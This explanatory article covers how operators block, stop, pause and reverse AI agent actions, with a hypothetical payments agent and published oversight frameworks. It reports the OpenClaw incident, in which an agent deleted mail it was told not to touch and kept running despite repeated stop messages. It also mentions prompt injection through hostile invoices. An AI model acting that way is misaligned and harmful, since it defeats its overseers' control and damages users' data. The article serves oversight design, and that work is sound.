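# Human Override of Autonomous AI Agents: Stopping and Reversing Actions, and Showing Operators How

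## What it means to override an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending a message, running a program, editing a database record or making a payment. An override is any human act that blocks, stops, pauses, redirects or reverses one of those actions. Overrides are much older than AI agents. A photographer can switch off a camera's automatic focus, and a pilot can take the controls back from an autopilot. With agents, people also need to override automation in office work, where one system may take thousands of actions a day and a few of them are very hard to undo.

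An AI agent's model acts through ordinary software called the harness, which passes the model's tool calls to the email server, database or bank and can refuse them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The operator is the person who supervises the running agent and may override it. The operator and the delegator can be different people. For example, a finance director may authorise an agent to pay suppliers while a clerk supervises it. Distinguishing these parts is useful because an override has to reach the right one. Cutting off the model has no effect on a payment that has already entered the environment, and Zhu and Cai warn against taking "an available takeover button as proof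 of effective control".

In this hypothetical example, an accounts-payable agent handles the bills that a company owes its suppliers. It takes 2,000 actions a day, which fall into four tiers according to how much harm they can do and how hard they are to undo.

| Tier | Actions | Number a day | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading records, drafting documents | 1,600 | 80% |
| 2 | Reversible edits to records | 340 | 17% |
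| 3 | Outgoing messages, small payments | 50 | 2.5% |
| 4 | Large payments, changes to suppliers' bank details | 10 | 0.5% |

A change of bank details is in the top tier because every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account, even though the change itself moves no money. Tier-3 and tier-4 actions, together called higher-tier actions, total 60 a day. If the agent works an eight-hour day, it acts about once every 14 seconds, takes a higher-tier action every 8 minutes and takes a tier-4 action every 48 minutes.

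### Five forms of override

Suppose the agent reads an invoice for $60,000 and picks up the wrong account number. The harness sends the payment order to the company's bank at 10:00, and the operator notices the mistake at 10:02.

| Form | What the operator does | What happens to the $60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | Refuses the action before it runs | It stays in the account, but 10:00 was the deadline |
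| Stop | Ends the agent's run | The agent sends no more orders; this one stands |
| Pause | Holds the agent where it is, to resume later | The order stands while the operator investigates |
| Redirect | Changes the agent's task or limits and lets it carry on | The agent leaves this supplier alone from now on; the order stands |
| Reverse | Undoes the effect of an action | It may come back, if the bank can still cancel |

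Pressing the stop button at 10:02 halts the agent but not the payment, because the bank already holds a valid instruction and has no reason to know that the agent has stopped. Getting the money back takes a separate request to the bank.

How far that second act can succeed depends on law and timing. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a section of the state's commercial code, a cancellation is effective if it reaches the bank in time to give it a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. After acceptance, cancellation requires the bank's agreement, unless the payment system's rules allow it without. If the bank has already sent its own order to the next bank, someone must cancel that order too. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the payment must also have been unauthorised or a mistake of a listed kind (a duplicate, a payee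 with no right to the money, or an amount larger than the payee was due). A payment sent to the wrong account number would probably qualify, but one that the company merely regrets, say because the goods are faulty, would not. If the bank agrees to cancel after acceptance, the company normally owes it any resulting loss and expense, including lawyers' fees, whether or not the cancellation works.

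If the company and its bank use a security procedure, the cancellation must also pass that procedure or get the bank's consent. An operator with full power to stop the agent may therefore lack the credentials to recall a payment the agent has sent.

Instant payments leave almost no time to reverse a transfer. FedNow is the US Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, and its federal rules, eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), require the recipient's bank to pay the recipient immediately after accepting the order. The bank may ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is not entitled to the money, but the operator cannot invoke this delay. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* describes instant payments as "final and irrevocable", with no guarantee of recovering money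 sent to a wrong number. The payment method, chosen before anyone saw a problem, therefore largely determines how much can still be reversed.

An override path is the steps an operator can take to override a given action and the time left to take them. At 9:59 the path for this payment was one click, with a minute left. At 10:02 it was a call to the bank and a security check, with an unknown number of minutes left. Over FedNow, the only path left may have been asking for the money back.

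Pausing and redirecting look weak in the table because the example starts after the mistake, but they are useful for the rest of the day's work. A stop ends the run, so someone has to restart it and work out which invoices it had finished. A pause keeps the agent's place while the queue grows, and a redirect lets the other suppliers be paid on time. European law makes some of the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the EU AI Act on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that the people in charge be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button that halts it in a safe state. The article does not name pausing or redirecting, though "intervene" is broad enough to cover both.

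### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches actions that go ahead without approval and can step in. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used "in the loop" for robots that fire only on a human command, "on the loop" for robots that fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and "out of the loop" for robots that fire with no human input. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, the phrase can mean a person who labels training data, which has little to do with override.

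Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate "in the loop" from "on the loop" more cleanly by asking what happens if the person contributes nothing. If the process then produces no output, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process runs anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. An approval, where the action waits until a person says yes, is a gate. A veto window, where the action goes ahead unless a person blocks it within a stated time, is a switch. The levels-of-automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places the two arrangements next to each other, at levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux think this makes a difference in kind look like a small difference in degree.

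If the operator in the payment example is at lunch when the $60,000 order comes up, an approval requirement holds the order until they return, and the worst likely result is a late payment. With a ten-minute veto window, the money is sent once the ten minutes pass. Both designs need the same attention from the operator, but when they don't get it, approval fails by delaying the payment and the veto window fails by letting it through.

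Neither position guarantees control. Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. In 2012 it held that no such weapon existed yet, but it reported doubts about the human supervision of a simpler, automatic US defence system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The operator had half a second to veto, according to Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quoted, and few operators were willing to overrule the machine. Approval gates can be just as ineffective. A person who clicks "approve" on every item without exercising judgment is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that this is oversight.

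They go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role, because someone whose approval is a necessary step is part of the process. For an agent's operator, this is partly a matter of wording, since refusing approval and using a veto both block the payment. But the concern is valid, because the same clerk may well approve large payments and monitor small ones. If she approves a supplier's new bank details in the morning, she is badly placed to question a payment to that account in the afternoon. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent layer of review when one person must hold both roles.

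Live supervision differs from reading the logs later. Supervision is live if the person can act before the agent's output takes effect, however long that takes. A clerk who reviews Monday's payments on Tuesday can change the agent's rules for Wednesday, but she can reverse Monday's payments only as far as the bank allows.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Approval and veto both depend on a person who can tell a bad action from a good one at the time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument that automation erodes this ability. Bainbridge was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are mostly checking that the automatic system works and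 taking over when it does not.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than running it normally. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

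Operators also need to know the current state of the process before they step in. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has not had that time and has to decide on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought the job of watching an automated system was close to impossible. Citing vigilance studies going back to 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than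 a person can, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

A clerk who enters every invoice by hand learns that a certain supplier bills about $5,000 a month and has had the same bank for years. After two years of supervising the agent instead, she knows this less well, and her successor may never have known it. If she watches only for tier-4 actions, the average gap between them is 48 minutes, well over Bainbridge's half hour. Watching everything means seeing a new line every 14 seconds, and 97% of the lines are reads, drafts and reversible edits.

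Bainbridge's 1983 paper about process plants seems to carry over only in part to an agent that pays invoices. It was a short argument built on other people's studies, with no new experiment, and some of it concerns the fine timing of manual control, which has no real counterpart in office work. The office is also an easier case in one respect. Bainbridge saw little difficulty where shutting down is simple and cheap, because the system should just do it automatically. The hard cases were things like an aircraft in flight, whereas most companies can stop paying bills for an hour. But the parts about knowledge and attention seem to apply in both settings, and later work repeats the pattern. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites it as the "lumberjack analogy", in which routine performance improves as the level of automation rises, but people become worse at monitoring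 and at reacting to failures.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument directly to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns developers who supervise coding agents and come to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, but some concerns people writing essays with a chatbot, which is a different activity. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise, as part of a plan that is already running. This is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't settle whether people will get better at it with practice.

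### Showing the override in time

An operator who cannot watch everything, and who knows the work less well each year, will often miss the chance to block an action. Proactive surfacing means showing the operator how to override the agent, without being asked, before or as an action starts. In the example, the operator could get a notice at 9:50 with the amount, a warning that the account number differs from the one on the last payment, and an explanation that the operator can block the order until 10:00, after which only the bank can cancel it. Without the notice, the operator would have the same power to block the order, but the button might be two menus deep, and the operator would probably learn of it at 10:02, after the deadline.

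If the override is announced at every step, an operator overseeing 2,000 actions a day would need more than 33 hours to read one day's notices, at a minute each. People stop reading long before that. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many prompts is now called approval fatigue, and Bainbridge had already remarked of alarms that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help". Restricting the notices to higher-tier actions reduces them to 60 a day, which take an hour to read. That is feasible, but it still interrupts the operator every eight minutes, mostly for payments and messages with nothing wrong with them, and the one notice that matters will look much like the others.

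## Sorting actions into tiers and choosing when the human decides

An operator can handle sixty notices a day only if they concern the right actions. If changes of bank details are classed as reversible edits, she gets no notice of the one action that can misdirect every later payment. If all outgoing email is in tier 4, she spends the day approving emails. Actions therefore have to be sorted into tiers before choosing whether a person decides before an action, during a short delay, or afterwards.

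### Assigning a tier

Whoever configures the agent can assign most tiers by first considering reversibility. An action that changes nothing, such as reading an invoice, starts in tier 1. An action that the operator can undo alone starts in tier 2. An action that needs someone else's cooperation to undo, such as the bank's, starts in tier 3. Reversibility also has a time limit. The operator can easily change back a corrected due date until the payment run reads it at 10:00, but doing so afterward achieves nothing.

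Size and spread come next, and they can only raise an action's tier. A payment above some limit, say $10,000, goes to tier 4. So does a change of bank details, even though the operator could undo it in seconds. An action that affects people outside the company belongs at least in tier 3, because correcting the company's records doesn't undo the effect on them. If the answers give different tiers, the action goes in the highest one.

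| Action | Can the operator undo it alone? | Size and spread | Outsiders affected? | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | None | No | 1 |
| Correct a due date | Yes, until the payment run | One invoice | No | 2 |
| Email a supplier with a query | No | One conversation | Yes | 3 |
| Pay $400 | No | $400 | Yes | 3 |
| Pay $60,000 | No | $60,000 | Yes | 4 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment | Yes | 4 |

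*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts the tools that everyday agents call by similar criteria: what a tool does (read, delete, send, spend and so on), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. The first two need separate labels because an action like reading a bank record is only a read but exposes financial data. Three people independently labelled 120 tools and agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently apply such criteria consistently, at least to written descriptions, since the annotators did not run the tools to check what they did.

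The last test is whether the user authorised this exact action, which is separate from how harmful it is. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for it, but it was harmless and looked helpful, and 98 of the 109 people prompted about it approved it. Another was reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. An action outside the instructions should move up at least one tier, however useful it looks.

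Authorisation is more useful when it is specific. "Pay this month's invoices" does not obviously cover an invoice whose account number changed yesterday. A user who says "Pay invoice 4471, $60,000, to the account ending 208" has in effect already approved that payment, but the approval no longer applies if the agent then proposes a different account number.

### How published schemes compare

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers of actions in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without approval. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and go ahead with the operator's knowledge. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person to approve them. AWS advises writing the tiers as policy rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act, so enforcement doesn't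 depend on the agent's memory.

AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a stricter baseline. Agents can read freely, but even a low-risk write needs one reviewer's approval, and financial transactions, deletions and external messages need stricter controls. For the accounts-payable agent, the three-tier scheme would let the 340 reversible edits run with at most a notice. AWS's baseline would add them to the queue, giving the operator 400 approvals a day, or one every 72 seconds. AWS also warns that reviewers who see every action start approving them without checking, so its baseline probably suits agents that write much less often than this one.

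AWS also allows standing permissions, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. It would tie each permission to a specific command, resource or set of parameters, make it revocable, and either exclude higher-risk actions or ask for confirmation again at intervals. In the example, a reviewer could grant standing permission for "emails to this supplier using the missing-invoice-number template" but not for "all emails", which would remove the person from a whole class of actions.

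Singapore's governance framework for AI agents has four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries the user has set. The trigger for unusual behaviour is a valuable addition because it can catch a small, routine-looking payment to a supplier the company has not used for three years.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead sorts agents by the role of the user. At level 1, the user is an "operator" who plans and drives the work and calls on the agent for help, which is nearly the reverse of an operator who supervises a running agent. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take direct control. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

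The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step still has little autonomy. This seems right, and it means that upgrading to a better model is not in itself a reason to relax a tier. But a single autonomy level for a whole agent is too coarse for supervising mixed work. In one day with the same agent, the clerk is an observer for 1,600 reads and drafts and an approver for ten tier-4 actions.

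Some guidance would also let approval requirements loosen as an agent proves reliable. But evidence of reliability accumulates fastest for low-tier actions, where errors matter least. After n actions without an error, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, provided that future actions resemble past ones. In 30 days without an error, an agent makes 10,200 tier-2 edits, which puts the upper limit on their error rate at 0.03%. It takes only 300 tier-4 actions in that time, so their upper limit is 1%, which still allows a serious error every ten working days.

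### Where tiers go wrong

Assigning tiers to actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Eight payments of $7,500 to one supplier are each in tier 3, but together they move $60,000. An agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example, if the payment tool returned an error for the full amount but accepted smaller ones. The harness can catch this by basing the tier on a running total for each supplier, so that the second payment, which brings the total to $15,000, needs approval. Sequences that combine different kinds of actions are harder to catch. Marking a supplier's second bank account as the default looks like an ordinary edit to a record, but it can send the next routine payment to the wrong account. A running total would not reveal this, so the edit itself has to be in tier 4 because it determines where payments go.

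An action's tier has to depend on its effect, whatever the size of the tool call that produces it. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a click means little in itself but is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A single shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can contain many steps and reach many files.

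Another failure is letting the agent assign tiers to its own actions. If the agent has misread an account number, it will probably also classify the payment as routine. A hostile invoice can make this worse by including text, aimed at the model, that describes a change of bank details as a minor correction. AWS advises against letting a language model make the final risk decision when it has been exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. Fixed rules should decide, and a model's assessment can be an optional input that the rules check again.

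A separate model does not fully solve this either. Yan gave a model the same category definitions as the human annotators and asked it to label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 unseen tools, it matched the full set of human action labels 69% of the time, or 90% if missing or extra secondary labels were not counted as errors. Yan then had it label ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. In a simulation where the user banned one category of action at a time, labeling mistakes let through 14% of the tools the ban should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its errors.

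Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so these rates are probably worse than in ordinary use. But none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, whereas an attacker's would be. Yan concludes that the labeller is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Yan's labeller also had no access to the contents of an individual call, so a tool that sends payments would get the same label whether it was sending $5 or $60,000. The solution is to combine an action's fixed properties with its context at the time. AWS lists frequency, time of day, source location and recent anomalies among the signals to add. In the payment example, the useful signals would be the amount, the age of the account number, and whether the supplier has ever sent an invoice at 3 a.m.

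In a study by Yan, users who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the agent's actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for users who approved or denied every action. A third group saw only the actions that a model had escalated. The rule-writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was running. Under their rules, 148 actions that went beyond the task still ran, and a person had approved 133 of them.

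It is unclear why the rule-writers approved more. The groups differed in several ways at once, and Yan kept recruiting for the rule-writing group after the others had closed. The difference between the rule-writing and model-escalation groups was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. But the result suggests that putting an action in the "ask" tier only ensures that a person will decide, and that person may decide badly.

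### Matching tiers to forms of control

The standard scale for dividing decisions between people and machines has ten levels and is usually credited to Sheridan and Verplank. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce a version of it. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 2, the machine offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5, the machine acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, the machine acts and must inform the person. At level 8, it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9, only if it decides to. At level 10, it ignores the person.

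Four of these levels fit the four tiers, in reverse order.

| Tier | Form of control | Level | If the operator does nothing | Actions a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Log only | 8 | The action stands | 1,600 |
| 2 | Notice with undo | 7 | The action stands | 340 |
| 3 | Veto window | 6 | The action runs when the window closes | 50 |
| 4 | Approval | 5 | The action waits | 10 |

Level 9 should not be used here because it lets the agent choose what to report, so the agent can leave out its own mistakes. For the same reason, log-only control works only if the harness writes the log and the agent cannot edit it. A notice with an undo option helps only while the undo still works, so a tier-2 edit made two minutes before the payment run should move up a tier or wait for the next run.

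Log-only control also suits small jobs better than large ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 software developers, 12 of them at one technology company, found that the developers delegated relatively small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. The study is not evidence that later review is enough for an agent that works unattended for a week.

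Researchers do not always use these words in the same way. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four arrangements in a simulated drone mission, with 41 participants in the analysis. In its "veto" condition, the drone marked a target as friendly or enemy and the person could change the label afterwards, which is level 7, a notice with undo. Anyone comparing studies of vetoes has to check whether the person could act before the machine did or only afterwards, a difference that is critical for payments.

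### Consent and exception

Human-factors researchers call level 5 management by consent. They call level 6 and above management by exception, where the machine proceeds unless the person steps in. The evidence only partly supports the natural expectation that management by consent is safer and management by exception takes less of the operator's effort.

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents in which air traffic control sent clearances and the automation proposed ways to carry them out. In every scenario, either the clearance contained goals that could not both be met or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing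 faults in how the automation would carry out a clearance, and worst when it did more than they expected.

These pilots were trained professionals with formal authority to refuse. Olson and Sarter attribute their difficulty to poor feedback from the system and to trouble predicting what it would do next. The clerk would face a similar problem if a request read "Pay invoice 4471?" but approving it also saved the account number on the invoice as the supplier's new default. She would check the amount and have no reason to suspect that anything else would change. An approval request therefore has to show everything the action will do, including side effects, so that she does not consent to something she has not seen.

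Management by exception dates from the early twentieth century, when Frederick Taylor recommended that factory managers see only condensed reports that highlighted unusual results. Dekker and Woods studied the idea in air traffic control, where a situation can get worse within minutes. Aviation planners were proposing to let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. The researchers taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the proposed rules and gave them incidents to resolve together, such as a communications failure, a line of thunderstorms or a loss of cabin pressure.

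Early intervention appealed to the controllers, but it added to their workload and was hard to justify when nothing had gone wrong yet. If they waited, intervening was easy to justify, but they had to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Having a computer flag the exceptions only moved this dilemma into the choice of a threshold, which Dekker and Woods found is typically set too early or too late. The evidence comes from careful simulation with real practitioners rather than operating experience, because the system they studied did not exist yet.

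Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, which is something unusual in the process, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is in charge is not handling the anomaly well. An invoice for twice the usual amount is an anomaly. The clerk needs to step in if the agent has scheduled the payment, but not if it has emailed the supplier to ask why the amount is so high. A rule that flags every invoice over $10,000 detects only the size, so it will interrupt her in both cases.

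The dilemma is milder for an office agent than for an air traffic controller, because stopping one payment early usually does little harm and does not disturb the others. A veto window therefore suits the 50 tier-3 actions. Tier-4 actions still need approval, and Olson and Sarter's result is a reminder that the value of approval depends on what the request lets the person see. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier research on drones in which performance improved most when the machine asked for consent, apparently because lower levels of automation left the person with too much work and higher levels left them unaware of what was happening.

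### Approving plans as well as actions

An operator can also decide earlier, by approving a plan for the morning's work before it starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not equally improve people's success at correcting a problematic action once it was visible.

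Reducing an agent's errors and catching them as they happen are separate ways of preventing harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes four serious errors a week and the operator catches half of them, so two get through. If approving a plan halves the errors and the operator still catches half of the rest, one gets through. But if she stops watching because she approved the plan, two get through, as many as before. The study's results suggest that plan approval should be used in addition to controls on individual actions.

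Participants' comments suggest one reason why correction lagged. Whether they intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment. A plan that lists "update supplier records" doesn't show that one of the updates changes bank details. Participants didn't rate any strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust. With 48 people and four strategies, the study is better at showing this general pattern than at ranking the strategies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more human involvement alone does not produce effective oversight.

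### When the operator does not answer

The length of a veto window can be set from how quickly the operator responds. Suppose she takes 5 minutes on average and her response times follow an exponential distribution, so she is equally likely to respond in the next minute however long the request has been waiting. The chance that a window of w minutes closes without a response is then e^(−w/5), which is 13.5% for a 10-minute window and about 5% for a 15-minute window. With 50 tier-3 actions a day, about seven would go ahead without a response under the shorter window and two or three under the longer one. Reducing the share to 1% would take a window of about 23 minutes.

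This is optimistic, because people also leave their desks. Suppose she takes an hour for lunch during the agent's eight-hour day, and actions arrive evenly throughout the day. Every 10-minute window that opens in the first 50 minutes of her lunch will close before she returns.

| Window | Unanswered, always at her desk | Unanswered, with an hour's lunch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 36.8% | 44.6% |
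| 10 minutes | 13.5% | 23.8% |
| 15 minutes | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 8.5% |

Lengthening the window helps a lot with slow responses but much less with absence, where adding a second reviewer helps more. Suppose the request passes to a colleague after 10 minutes and the colleague has another 10. If both are at their desks, the chance that neither responds is 13.5% of 13.5%, or 1.8%, the same as if the first person had 20 minutes. With lunch included, the first person alone would miss 11.9% of the 20-minute windows, but the pair would miss only 3.2% if the colleague stays at her desk. AWS recommends this kind of escalation to secondary reviewers, or a safe default when nobody is available.

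If nobody responds, the action must either go ahead or stay on hold. A veto window that defaults to "hold" is an approval request with a reminder. AWS treats blocking the operation as the typical safe fallback, but holding also delays good actions. Let p be the chance that an unanswered action is bad, L the loss if a bad action runs, and D the loss from delaying a good one. Going ahead has the lower expected loss when pL < (1 − p)D, or equivalently when p < D/(D + L).

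For a $400 payment with a $4 late fee, the limit is 4/404, so "go" is the cheaper default if fewer than about one payment in 100 is wrong. A well-tested agent could plausibly meet that standard. For a change of bank details that could misdirect $60,000, where a delay costs perhaps $10 of someone's time, the limit is about one in 6,000. Changes of bank details should hold by default, because showing that the agent meets this limit would take about 18,000 changes without an error. Even if all ten tier-4 actions each day were such changes, that would take seven years.

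The comparison also relies on an average error rate, but errors may be worse than average when the human doesn't respond. For example, a thief can send the company a false invoice at noon because the clerk is at lunch. That timing helps the thief if the default is "go" but not if it is "hold", which is a reason to hold some actions even when their average error rate is below the limit.

Holding actions for approval can also cause problems. If all 60 higher-tier actions were held, the clerk would come back from lunch to seven or eight requests, some of them now urgent, and might approve them all to clear the queue. If only tier-4 actions are held, she will usually find one request. Much of the harm from holding also comes from asking late. The $60,000 payment was due at 10:00, so when the agent asked at 9:50, she had only ten minutes to answer before risking a late fee. If it had asked the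 previous afternoon, she would have had time to answer before the payment was due.

"Hold" is also the wrong default when the action itself prevents harm. If the agent spots a duplicate payment order and proposes to cancel it before the bank accepts it, waiting for the clerk lets the duplicate through, and recovering the money may mean asking a stranger to return it. A wrongly cancelled payment can be sent again the next day, so the agent should go ahead with the cancellation if the clerk doesn't respond.

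## Building a stop that works

An operator uses a stop when something has already gone wrong and the agent should do nothing more, whereas approvals and veto windows block a single action before it runs. Stopping everything is hard because within a few hours the agent has work under way in several places, and closing its application window ends only some of it.

An agent runs in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and the results so far, the model returns a proposed tool call, and the harness carries it out. A complete stop has to reach six things, some of them outside the loop.

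| What the stop must reach | What happens if it doesn't |
| --- | --- |
| The model's next call | The agent moves on to the next invoice |
| Running tool calls | A script that the agent started keeps sending payment orders |
| Sub-agents | A helper agent finishes the 30 invoices it received |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | The 2 p.m. payment run goes ahead without the agent |
| Credentials | Any program that holds the agent's password can still log in to the bank |
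| Network access | Anything the operator overlooked keeps its connection |

Blocking the model's next call is the easiest part. The harness checks for a stop before each request to the model and again before each tool call. The second check is needed because the model may have proposed an action, such as a payment, just before the operator pressed the button.

Tool calls that are already running are harder to stop. If the harness only disconnects, the program it called may keep running, so the stop has to send that program a cancellation or kill its process. If a tool allows neither, the harness should record the outcome as unknown so that nobody assumes, for example, that a payment failed and sends it again.

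A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a job. It often runs as a separate process that can keep running after its parent stops, so the harness has to keep a list of every sub-agent. The harness also has to block new sub-agents before it stops the existing ones, or one that starts in between will keep running. Scheduled jobs may be in a different system. Unless each job is labeled with the agent's name, the operator must either pause every job in the company or guess which ones belong to the agent.

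Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the harness has failed, because the bank's own login check refuses the agent. But some systems accept an access token, a temporary digital pass, until the expiry time written into it, without checking with the issuer whether it is still valid. On those systems, an agent may be able to keep using a revoked eight-hour token for up to eight hours. Issuing 15-minute tokens limits that delay to 15 minutes.

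Cutting the network catches whatever the other steps missed, but it normally comes last because it also blocks the requests that would cancel a running job. In an emergency, the operator can still do it first and accept a messier cleanup.

### Why a message is not enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting mail. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director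 Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue said the inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit within what the model can read at once. The shortened version omitted her instruction to wait. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox.

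Her original instruction and her later messages shared a weakness because both were text for the model to read. A message may go unread until the current step ends, and even then the model has to act on it. Training can make an agent more willing to stop, but a stop that depends on the model's cooperation is least reliable when the model itself has gone wrong. A check in the harness, or in the infrastructure beneath it, works regardless of how the model handles the conversation.

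OpenClaw may have had such a check. According to PC Gamer, someone told Yue in a reply that sending the single word "stop" aborts the agent's current task, and that she would have had to repeat it if several tasks were queued. She had used the word only inside longer messages. PC Gamer's writer found it strange that she never tried it alone and raised the possibility that the episode wasn't real. The evidence is thin, consisting of her own posts and screenshots, but she had little to gain from a story in which she called her error a "rookie mistake". If the reply was right, the stop existed, but Yue didn't find it while she was frightened and typing on her phone.

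One command in the screenshots also carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command was a loop, it would have kept deleting mail without further calls from the model, so blocking the model's next call would not have stopped it.

Afterwards the agent wrote an apology that said "It won't happen again", but this was only more text from the same model and had no effect on what it could do next. The operator needs confirmation from the systems the agent was using. A stop button that turns grey confirms only that she pressed it. To know that all activity has stopped, she needs the harness to report that no tool calls or sub-agents are running, that the agent's jobs are on hold, and that a test login with its credentials fails. In the payment example, the display could read "Stopped at 10:02:14. One order cancelled, one unknown, three jobs on hold", and she would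 know which order to call the bank about. If the harness can't confirm all this within about ten seconds, the display should warn her so that she can cut the network.

### Abrupt and orderly stops

Factories have dealt with a similar problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, each with a fairly close equivalent for agents.

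| Category | On a machine | For an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the processes, revoke the credentials and cut the network immediately |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Refuse new actions, finish or cancel the current one, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on | Finish the current action and wait, with credentials still valid |

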